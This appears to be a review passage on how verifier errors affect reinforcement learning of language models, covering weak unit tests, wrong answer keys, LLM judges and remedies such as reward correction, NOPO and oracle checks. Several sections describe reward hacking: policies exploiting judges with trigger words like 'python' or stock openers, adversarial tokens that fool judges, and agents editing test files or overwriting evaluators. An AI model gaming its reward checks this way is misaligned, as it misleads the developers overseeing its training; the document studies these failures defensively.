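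## Which false positives go unexploited, and what do they still cost?

When a verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on only one task, the policy has little to exploit, because the same answer gets no reward on other tasks. In the most careful experiment on such errors, weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8 points but did not measurably change average accuracy on new problems. Wrong answer keys also affect one task each, but they lowered accuracy by up to about 10 points, probably because they reject the correct answer as well as accepting a wrong one. Policies have also failed to exploit some triggers that apply to every task, such as a response length that is hard to hit or a keyword that is rewarded only half the time.

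### Training on weak tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of training a policy on unit tests with natural false positives. A wrong program that passes MBPP's few tests will pass them every time the policy writes it. MBPP+ extends the benchmark with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained some policies with the original tests as the reward and others with only the extra tests, using the same problems, seeds and compute.

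Zhang trained the main model, a small programming model called Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 problems for 400 steps, with groups of eight, no KL penalty, and five seeds for each set of tests. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main question and the criterion for answering it. The question was whether training on the original tests would lower the model's score by 1.5 points or more on 292 other problems, scored with extra tests.

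The policies trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The training rewards differed much more. About 59% of programs earned a reward from the original tests and about 50% from the extra tests, a difference of 8.37 points. Nearly all of that difference came from programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These were 8.8% of all the programs and about 15% of the rewarded ones. (Zhang gives the 8.8% as a share of rewarded programs, but the counts only fit a share of all programs.)

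Zhang classified all 2,821 of these programs under written rules and found that 47.57% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, disputed conventions or time limits. One problem, for example, asks for the longest run of capital letters. Its expected outputs came from a solution with a bug, so they are wrong for 48 of the 102 extra tests. The share of programs judged wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang identified more failures with these other causes. Wrong programs therefore made up about 4% of all programs and 7% of rewarded ones.

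The extra tests remove many false positives but also reject some correct programs, which complicates the comparison. If both kinds of error slightly reduce accuracy, their effects would partly cancel out in the 0.20-point gap.

### Did training teach the errors?

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model. A problem's leakiness was the share of its programs passing the original tests that then failed the extra tests. Leakiness predicted where false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (0.79 after controlling for difficulty). On the 77 problems with measured leakiness above zero, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

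False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This change is too small to distinguish from chance, so it isn't evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the tests. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the policy did not settle on one wrong program either.

Zhang also sampled new programs from three untrained models on 11 problems where false positives persisted, and kept only those that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11, these programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained policies' false positives did. (The count is 7 or 10 with other ways of averaging across the models.) Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made and did not introduce new ones.

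The rewards did sometimes favor incorrect programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only false positives received positive advantages. The errors' presence before training also doesn't explain why they failed to spread, because stock openers such as "Thought process:" probably appeared in ordinary responses too before they came to dominate the output of the policy that Zhao and colleagues trained.

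A better explanation may be that each error had few chances to be reinforced. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 programs per run, so each problem appeared only about three times. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem could earn a reward only those few times, while a trigger that works on every problem can earn one at every step.

Zhang checked for slower growth by running two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, for 800 steps with three seeds for each set of tests. The share of groups in which only false positives earned a reward did not grow in either model. The DeepSeek runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 points over the whole run, while the Llama runs had only a 37% chance of detecting a rise of about four points. Both sets of runs reused the same 250 problems, so they don't show what would happen on harder or longer tasks.

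### How much damage could the experiment have detected?

The policies in the main experiment didn't learn much from either set of tests. Average accuracy on the 292 other problems rose by about 2 points, so the upper bound of 0.75 points is more than a third of the total gain. The runs were also far smaller than those of Huang and colleagues, whose policy sampled millions of responses before it began to exploit its judge.

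Random errors at a similar rate might have done just as little harm. If we take the extra tests as the standard, the original tests had a false-positive rate of about 18%, so J was about 0.8. Hou also found no measurable loss from random noise at that level. So the result shows that these false positives did little damage in a short run, but not that they are safer than random ones.

One exploratory result hints that the average hides some harm. Policies trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind on the 47 held-out MBPP problems whose own original tests were weak, but almost level on the other 81. A general habit that earns rewards wherever tests are weak, such as neglecting unusual inputs, would explain this pattern. But five problems account for 60% of the gap, and for the DeepSeek model the gap was 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

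### How a wrong answer key makes both errors

If the correct answer to a problem is 15 but the key has 12, the checker rejects every 15 and accepts every 12. The false-negative rate on this problem is 100%, so

J = 1 − FPR − 1 = −FPR

J can't be positive, however accurately the checker compares answers. But weak tests still accept correct programs, so J stays above zero unless they also accept every wrong program.

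The size of the effect depends on how often the policy gives the key's wrong answer. In a group of eight, suppose two responses give the correct answer, 15, three give the key's wrong answer, 12, and three give other wrong answers. The three that match the key get an advantage of +1.29, while the other five, including the two correct ones, get −0.77. If the key's answer is instead 417, which no response gives, every reward is 0 and there is no update.

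Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested both situations by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems. The wrong keys were answers the same model had given in some runs and random integers from 1 to 1,000 in others.

Zhu and Kang took the model's wrong answers from a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built for *Spurious Rewards*. Training on this dataset had seemed to do little harm, even though every key was supposedly wrong. But 8 of the 20 keys that Zhu and Kang inspected were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because a checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They checked the whole set with language models and samples of it by hand, then removed 16.4%, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

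### What wrong keys cost

Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answer keys rose. The average loss across five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%. Part of this loss may come from having fewer correct keys. A run that left out the mislabelled problems would separate this effect from the harm of rewarding wrong answers, but the published comparisons don't include one.

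Other comparisons suggest that wrong answer keys harm the policy as well as wasting training problems. A policy trained only on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, its chance of solving the problem at least once was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. Its responses also became shorter and less varied.

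The policy's average training reward was 149% higher when the answer keys were its own wrong answers than when they were correct. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the policy for answers it already tends to give, so it explores fewer alternatives.

Even so, the policy did not collapse on new problems. With a single attempt, it was still slightly more accurate than the untrained model, although J was zero or negative on nearly every training problem. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, by contrast, random errors with J = −0.1 reduced accuracy to 0.16%. A likely reason is that the random errors favoured wrong programs of every kind, so a general tendency to write bad code earned reward on every problem. A wrong key rewards only one wrong answer to one problem, and that answer is usually useless on the next.

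Random integers did much more damage. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though these runs stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. This is surprising because a policy rarely matches a random key, so most groups should produce no update. The few accidental matches may be the cause, since a single accepted response in a group of 16, the size used here, gets an advantage of +3.9, and an optimizer such as Adam can turn even small, rare gradients into sizeable steps. Random keys also slightly favour policies that always answer with a whole number, because a fraction can never match. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

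Changing the algorithm didn't solve the problem. When half of the answer keys were wrong, five alternatives to plain GRPO all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. One was Cai and colleagues' correction for random errors, which was given the true noise rate. If the correct answer is 15 but the checker compares the policy's answer with 12, rescaling the rewards can't help the policy find 15.

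### Keys that people got wrong

To study natural errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%). They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. Training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set.

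This is stronger evidence of practical harm than the maths experiment, because the errors were real and the models much larger. But it is less informative about how the harm occurs. If annotators often make the same mistake, such as forgetting to remove duplicate rows, a policy can learn that mistake and repeat it on new questions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from such shared mistakes and how much from errors unique to individual keys.

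### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner and colleagues) and *Noisy Data is Destructive* (Zhu and Kang) concern different errors, though their titles seem to contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues redrew their group flips each time a problem came up, and their settings imply that each of the 374 training problems came up about 33 times. With 20% flips, the rewards for a typical problem were reversed about 7 times and correct about 26 times, so the correct rewards usually outweighed the reversed ones. If 20% of the answer keys had been wrong instead, about 75 problems would have had the wrong key all 33 times.

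Plesner and colleagues found the same tolerance in a small test on GPQA's science questions. Qwen3-8B's best score rose from 0.540 before training to 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% of rewards flipped. They ran each setting only once.

The table also includes Zhang's weak tests and the "python" trigger from the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Losses are relative to clean training, except in Zhang's case, where they are relative to training on the extra tests. The results come from different tasks and models.

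| Study | Error | Does it recur on every visit? | Can one habit earn rewards on many tasks? | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups flipped at random | no | no | 0.6 |
| Zhang | weak tests accept some wrong programs | yes | little sign of it | 0.20 |
| Zhu and Kang | the model's own wrong answers as keys | yes | no | 1.5 to 9.8 |
| Egashira and colleagues | any response with "python" passes | yes | yes | 85 (Qwen) |

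Gupta and Joshi also attribute the apparent contradiction to the kind of noise. They classify weak MBPP tests and the use of the model's own wrong answers as answer keys as errors that the policy cannot exploit. That description doesn't quite fit the wrong keys, because the policy earned much more reward from them than from correct ones. It could exploit each wrong key on the problem that key belonged to, but the exploit did not carry over to other problems.

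Whether a false positive transfers to other problems depends on why the verifier accepts it. With 12,769 problems and 64 per step, a particular wrong answer key comes up about once every 200 steps, but a keyword that fools the verifier on every problem can earn rewards on all 64 in every step. Training on the keyword also strengthens the same few words each time, while thousands of wrong keys strengthen thousands of different answers.

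Errors that look specific to one task can share a cause. In the train puzzles that Helff and colleagues studied, every puzzle needed a different list of names, but listing the names worked on all of them. Similarly, if a set of programming problems lacks tests for empty inputs, a policy can skip that case in every problem and still earn full reward. To find out whether false positives are task-specific, a developer has to look for a habit that would pass many of the tasks, even if the accepted answers all differ.

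## How can a verifier be built and checked with this asymmetry in mind?

A developer who wants to avoid exploitable false positives has to look for them directly, because neither a low measured FPR nor a high J rules them out. Most remedies for verifier errors reduce one kind of error and do little about the others. Some lower the false-negative rate by adding a judge that the policy may learn to exploit.

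### Measuring both rates

The error rates that matter are those on the policy's own responses. To measure them, the developer samples some of these responses, has a person or a much stronger checker label each one as correct or wrong, and compares the labels with the verifier's. The developer estimates the FNR from the correct responses and the FPR from the wrong ones. If the policy is right 70% of the time, the developer needs about 1,000 labelled responses to get 300 wrong ones.

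Suppose the verifier accepts none of those 300 wrong responses. If its true FPR were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the FPR is below about 1%. In general, when there are no false positives, the 95% upper bound on the FPR is roughly 3 divided by the number of wrong responses.

This bound assumes that the responses are independent. Suppose the 300 wrong responses came in groups of eight per prompt, and the verifier's errors clustered as strongly as the checker failures with an intraclass correlation of 0.53. The sample would be equivalent to about 64 independent responses, and the bound would rise to about 4.6%. Taking one response from each of 300 prompts avoids this clustering.

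A verifier whose false-positive rate is bounded at 1% can still have a trigger, a phrase that makes it accept any wrong response. If one wrong response in 1,000 contains the phrase, a sample of 300 wrong responses will miss it 74% of the time. A training run that samples hundreds of responses per step will produce it within a few steps.

Developers can look for rare triggers by giving the verifier responses that are wrong by construction, such as an empty answer, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Li and colleagues automated this by searching a judge's own likely outputs for tokens that fool it. Gupta and Joshi report that these tokens pushed the FPR above 90% for 22 of 24 pairs of judge and dataset, which is an upper bound on the danger. More realistic tokens, appended to a response, fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time and judges based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23%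 of the time. These tests cover only the triggers that developers try, so passing them is weaker evidence about a verifier than failing them.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers publish both error rates, measured on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting the verifier's version, its settings for extracting answers, and how often it returns no valid verdict.

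### What a second judge gains and risks

The usual remedy for false negatives is a second judge that rechecks rejected responses. Suppose an answer checker has an FNR of 12% and an FPR of 0. The second judge accepts 80% of the correct responses it sees and 5% of the wrong ones. If a is the first of these shares and b the second, the combined rates are

new FNR = FNR × (1 − a)

new FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR) × b

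The FNR falls from 12% to 2.4%, the FPR rises from 0 to 5%, and J rises from 0.88 to 0.926. When the checker's own FPR is 0, the second judge raises J only if b is below a × FNR, which is 9.6% here. If the checker's FNR were 5% instead of 12%, the same judge would lower J from 0.95 to 0.94.

The verifier accepted no wrong responses before this change. How many it now rewards depends on the policy's accuracy. About 1% of accepted responses are wrong when the policy is 80% accurate, 17% when it is 20% accurate, and 72% on a problem that it solves once in fifty attempts.

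The 5% FPR is also only a starting value. If the policy finds a phrase that the second judge always accepts, the FPR can rise to 100%, and J would fall from 0.926 to slightly below zero. By choosing the second judge, the developer avoids a known 12% loss of correct rewards but accepts an unknown chance of an exploit.

TinyV is a judge of this kind. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong. Some were real answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, and others were equivalent rewritings produced by a larger model. TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". A version that wrote out an analysis first was too slow for training. TinyV increases the resources needed for training by about 6%. Using it during training on problems prone to false negatives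 raised average accuracy over four maths benchmarks by 2.6 to 2.8 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, the hybrid of rules and judge that Huang and colleagues tested gave a gain of 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

Cai and colleagues benefited less from the same idea. They trained four models on DeepScaleR with a rule-based checker and had TinyV recheck the answers it rejected. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six maths benchmarks.

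| Model | Before training | Rules alone | Judge alone | Rules, then TinyV | Rules, TinyV and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Rechecking lowered the average for three of the four models. A likely reason is that rules can easily check most of DeepScaleR's answers, which leaves the judge few false negatives to correct but does not reduce its false positives. Using a judge as the only source of reward did worse than using rules for every model and left Llama-3.2-3B below its starting accuracy.

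Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If two judges each accepted 5% of wrong answers independently, requiring both to accept would lower the FPR to 0.25%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used together as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

### Precision or J?

Researchers disagree about which number a developer should maximize. Plesner and colleagues advise prioritizing precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct), whereas Rad and colleagues advise maximizing J. Gupta and Joshi list the disagreement as unresolved.

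J is useful because, unlike precision, it accounts for the correct responses a verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts 5% of correct responses and no wrong ones has perfect precision, but its J is 0.05 and most groups would produce no update. Precision also changes with the policy's accuracy. The two-stage checker above has 28% precision on the problem the policy solves once in fifty attempts and 99% when the policy is 80% accurate, but its J is the same in both cases.

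The argument for precision over J is that J weights FNR and FPR equally, although only false positives can reward a policy for being wrong. The group-flip experiments by Plesner and colleagues can't settle this, because swapping the two rates didn't change the noise in their design.

Before training, the verifier that accepted any response with the word "python" had precision and J close to 1, but training with it ruined both base models. Egashira and colleagues conclude that developers need diagnostics for particular error patterns, because overall error rates and J don't predict the outcome.

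Gupta and Joshi argue that replacing rules with a judge trades a benign error for a dangerous one only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. This suggests first discarding verifiers whose false positives the policy could plausibly trigger, then comparing the rest by J. Where the policy rarely succeeds, precision is worth checking separately, because most of the rewards may go to wrong answers.

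Average accuracy is still a rough way to screen verifiers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But Gupta and Joshi also report that xVerify improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, even though it marks a fixed set of answers far more accurately than Math-Verify.

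### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows the error rates, another option is to keep the verifier and adjust its rewards. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward with

(reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. On average, a correct response then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

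The backward correction increases the variance of the reward. The gap between the two corrected rewards is 1/J, which is about 1.4 at J = 0.7 but 10 at J = 0.1, so each remaining error has a larger effect when J is small. The correction also requires both the FPR and the FNR, and the FPR is usually harder to estimate.

The forward correction needs only the FNR. It multiplies the update for each accepted response by FNR and the update for each rejected response by FNR − 1. With an FNR of 20%, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. If the FPR is 10%, a correct response gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. The correction therefore lowers the probability of wrong responses and, on average, gives correct ones no direct push. Because the probabilities add up to 1, lowering the wrong ones raises the correct ones. The expected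 update points in the same direction as with clean rewards, and the unknown FPR affects only its length.

Either correction has to bypass GRPO's normalization. In a group of eight responses with two accepted, the backward correction changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.29 and −0.14, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 and −0.58 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in the update in place of the usual advantages.

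This makes the gains harder to explain. Under random errors, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, and Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The forward correction also subtracts a constant, 1 − FNR, from the reward, whereas GRPO subtracts the group mean. If the verifier rejects a whole group, GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction lowers the probability of every response in the group. A run with clean rewards and the same constant baseline would show how much of the improvement comes from correcting errors.

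Correcting for natural verifier errors has produced modest gains. In the table above, the forward correction beat rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data, then used a backward-type correction to gain up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code.

With artificial errors, the effect can be much larger. In one test by Cai and colleagues, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, though Gupta and Joshi give the uncorrected score as 20.4%. The model reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Because this verifier made both kinds of error, the loss can't be attributed to false negatives alone.

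Wrong estimates of the error rates hurt the backward correction more than the forward correction. When Cai and colleagues gave the backward correction rates that were too high, its denominator shrank and accuracy dropped, but rates that were too low did little harm. The forward correction gave nearly the same accuracy for FNR estimates from 10% to 30%, when the true FNR was 20%.

Neither correction can repair a wrong answer key, as Zhu and Kang's test of the forward correction showed. An exploit would defeat both for a similar reason. Each correction gives all accepted responses the same value, so a wrong answer with a working trigger gets as much credit as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi know of no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive.

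### Learning only from rejections

When acceptances are unreliable, training can ignore them. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, propose a method called NOPO that lowers the probability of rejected responses and never directly raises that of accepted ones. (This is a different team from the one that built TinyV.)

They first measured how reliable each verifier's acceptances and rejections were. On three coding benchmarks, 21% to 65% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests were wrong. On logic puzzles, where the verifier checked only the format and a few constraints, 73% of accepted answers were wrong. When the same model checked its own maths answers for errors, 46% of the answers it accepted were wrong, but about 96% of its rejections were correct. The researchers treat every rejection by the tests and constraints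 as correct by construction, but real test suites sometimes reject valid programs.

For each rejected response, NOPO's loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

where p is the response's current probability, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β controls how sharply the push weakens. The downward push has a strength of 1 when the two probabilities are equal. With β = 1, it drops to 0.18 once the response is ten times less likely than it was under the reference model. This stops the training from suppressing the same mistake forever.

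NOPO then multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If the verifier accepted 12 of 16 responses, the other 4 get a weight of 0.75. If it accepted none, the weight is 0, because lowering the probability of 16 bad answers doesn't indicate what a better answer might be.

The researchers compared NOPO with GRPO on five benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. GRPO was better on single attempts. The table gives Qwen3-4B's results on two coding benchmarks, in percent.

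| Benchmark and method | One attempt | Any of 16 | Any of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| CodeContests, GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| CodeContests, NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, before training | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, GRPO | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, NOPO | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

NOPO therefore suits a developer who can sample many answers and has a reliable way to pick the right one. A developer who needs a single good answer would lose about 10 points on CodeContests by using NOPO instead of GRPO. NOPO also needs a verifier that catches many mistakes. The self-checking model flagged only 9% to 13% of wrong maths answers, and in that setting, NOPO did slightly worse than GRPO when used with the larger Qwen3-8B.

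These experiments don't show that NOPO prevents exploitation, because GRPO also improved in the same runs and there was no collapse to prevent. NOPO removes the direct reward for an exploit, but an exploit that is never rejected still has an advantage. Lowering the probability of rejected responses raises the probability of others, which can include wrong answers containing a trigger that always passes.

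A more cautious alternative is to discard doubtful verdicts of either kind. In *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the training system applies an update when the verifier's confidence is high and discards it when confidence is low. For cases in between, it calls a second verifier, up to a fixed number of calls, and applies the update only if the two verdicts match.

The confidence thresholds are chosen on a labelled sample so that, with high probability, the share of applied updates that point the wrong way stays below a target. With a target of 8%, Qwen3.5-0.8B trained on GSM8K using 41% of its proposed updates, and 7.0% of those pointed the wrong way. If the same number of updates had been chosen at random, that share would have been 2.6 percentage points higher.

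The guarantee can require many labels. With ten candidate sets of thresholds and 95% confidence, the published bound has a margin of √(ln(600)/2n) for n labelled cases. If the system applies 40% of updates, certifying the 8% target takes about 5,600 labels when 2% of the applied updates are harmful, and about 200,000 when 7% are. Hu and colleagues also require a new certificate whenever the policy or verifier changes. Their target counts wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers as equally harmful, so a developer worried about exploits would need a separate limit for false positives.

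### Removing known exploits

Once probing has found a trigger, the developer can train the judge to reject it. Li and colleagues did this with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Gupta and Joshi report that the mean number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and that all eight collapses across the two datasets disappeared. This evidence is among the strongest for any defence because the researchers tested the defence during reinforcement learning and over ten seeds.

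When Li and colleagues repeated the search against the hardened judges, they found new tokens that the judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. In the replicator model, an exploit spreads only if it earns more reward than honest attempts, so a token accepted 9% of the time would not spread on problems the policy solves more often than that, but it could spread on the hardest ones. Zhao and colleagues hardened a judge by adding truncated responses, labelled as wrong, to its training data. According to Gupta and Joshi, this cut acceptance of stock openers and similar tricks to 0.1%, but the test used only fixed responses.

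Changing how training uses the judge is sometimes enough to prevent exploitation. Agrawal and colleagues saw a policy exploit a process reward model that supplied the whole reward. Gupta and Joshi report no such exploitation when they used the process reward model only for groups in which every rollout had failed the ordinary check.

Unit-test verifiers can be hardened by repairing the test suites that accept wrong programs. Zhang's audit of 16 sampled programs per problem identified where wrong programs would earn rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of these false positives. They also describe an automated loop by Rajan that repaired 9 of 11 hackable software tasks for $3.60.

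Easy repairs to a verifier should also be checked, because most of the tests that Rajan's model wrote rejected the reference patch. A developer should keep a new test only if the reference solution passes it and the known exploit fails it. The test may still reject other valid solutions, so it helps to run it on several independently written correct programs.

How much a repair improves the policy depends on what the leak rewards. Zhang found almost no difference in accuracy between models trained on leaky tests and models trained on longer suites. Repair is more urgent when a single habit, such as editing the test file, lets the model pass many tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that hardened graders cut the exploit rate on multi-step tasks from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success, though they measured this in evaluation, not training.

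Developers also have to correct errors in the answer keys directly. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked for them. If a policy first learns from another model's solutions, the developer should keep only those that actually solve the task, not all that pass the tests, since a policy can learn an exploit from a few bad examples.

### Alternating with an oracle

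Some tasks have a reliable check that is too expensive to use on every response. To test whether occasional use is enough, Egashira and colleagues switched between a faulty verifier and a perfect one in their arithmetic task.

In runs that would otherwise have plateaued, using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps let accuracy keep rising towards the clean level, though with a delay. Runs with the "python" trigger still collapsed, only a little more slowly. Preventing that collapse required the perfect verifier every 2 steps. With 256 rollouts per step and 500 steps, that means marking 64,000 rollouts with the perfect verifier, compared with 12,800 when it is used once every 10 steps.

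In most cases the trigger persisted. The faulty verifier's FPR still rose to 1, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. A response with both earns the maximum reward from either verifier. Once every response contains the trigger, the policy learns only on the oracle steps.

This also suggests why the frequency of oracle steps matters. Between oracle steps, a wrong response with "python" earns as much reward as a correct one and more than an ordinary mistake. If too many steps in a row use the faulty verifier, the policy may stop producing correct responses before the oracle can reinforce them. Those steps also waste much of the computation, so once the trigger has spread, a developer would do better to stop using the faulty verifier and spend the remaining budget on oracle steps.

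### What to watch during training

The most direct warning sign is a growing gap between the verifier reward and the oracle reward. The developer can estimate it by sending a random sample of rollouts to a stronger check. The gap equals

FPR × (1 − accuracy) − FNR × accuracy

so the two errors can hide each other. With both rates at 12% and an accuracy of 50%, the gap is zero even though 12% of the marks are wrong. It is safer to track false positives and false negatives separately.

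If the error rates stay constant, the gap shrinks or becomes negative as the policy improves, because the verifier has fewer wrong answers to accept and more correct ones to reject. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, the gap falls from +4 points at 20% accuracy to −14 points at 80%. A gap that grows while the verifier reward rises therefore suggests the FPR is rising.

The best place to look for exploits is among accepted responses, because an exploit must earn rewards to spread. If 1% of accepted responses use an exploit, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Under the slower version of the replicator model, an exploit that starts in one response in 1,000 reaches this 1% level after about nine-tenths of the time it needs to reach half of all responses. In a run like that of Huang and colleagues, where the rewards separated after about 450 steps, this would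 leave roughly 45 steps of warning, so checking every 100 steps could miss this period.

Where possible, the stronger check should use a different method from the verifier. A larger judge model may accept the same tricks, whereas hidden tests or human review are less likely to make the same errors.

Sudden uniformity in the policy's responses is easier to check for because it needs no oracle. Checking for it would have exposed the collapse of Zhao and colleagues' policy onto a stock phrase. Developers can track response length, the most common openings, and how often the same final answer appears on unrelated problems. A rise in the share of groups in which every response earns a reward is ambiguous, because the policy may be exploiting the verifier or may have learned to solve the problems. But if the verifier accepts several different final answers to a maths problem that has only one correct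 answer, at least some of them must be false positives.

Some exploits produce varied outputs. The lists of train names that Helff and colleagues found differ from puzzle to puzzle, and Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, as a sign of healthy training. Automated detectors help only partly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) for detecting planted exploits by coding agents rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it was shown ten attempts side by side. For exploits that depended on a program's meaning, the scores stayed between 0 and 0.4.

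Detecting an exploit doesn't repair a policy that has learned it. Wu and Tang lowered the advantage of responses that their detector associated with overwriting the evaluator, and Gupta and Joshi report that the exploit rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. A developer who saves regular checkpoints can return to a policy from before the exploit spread, fix the verifier and resume training from there.
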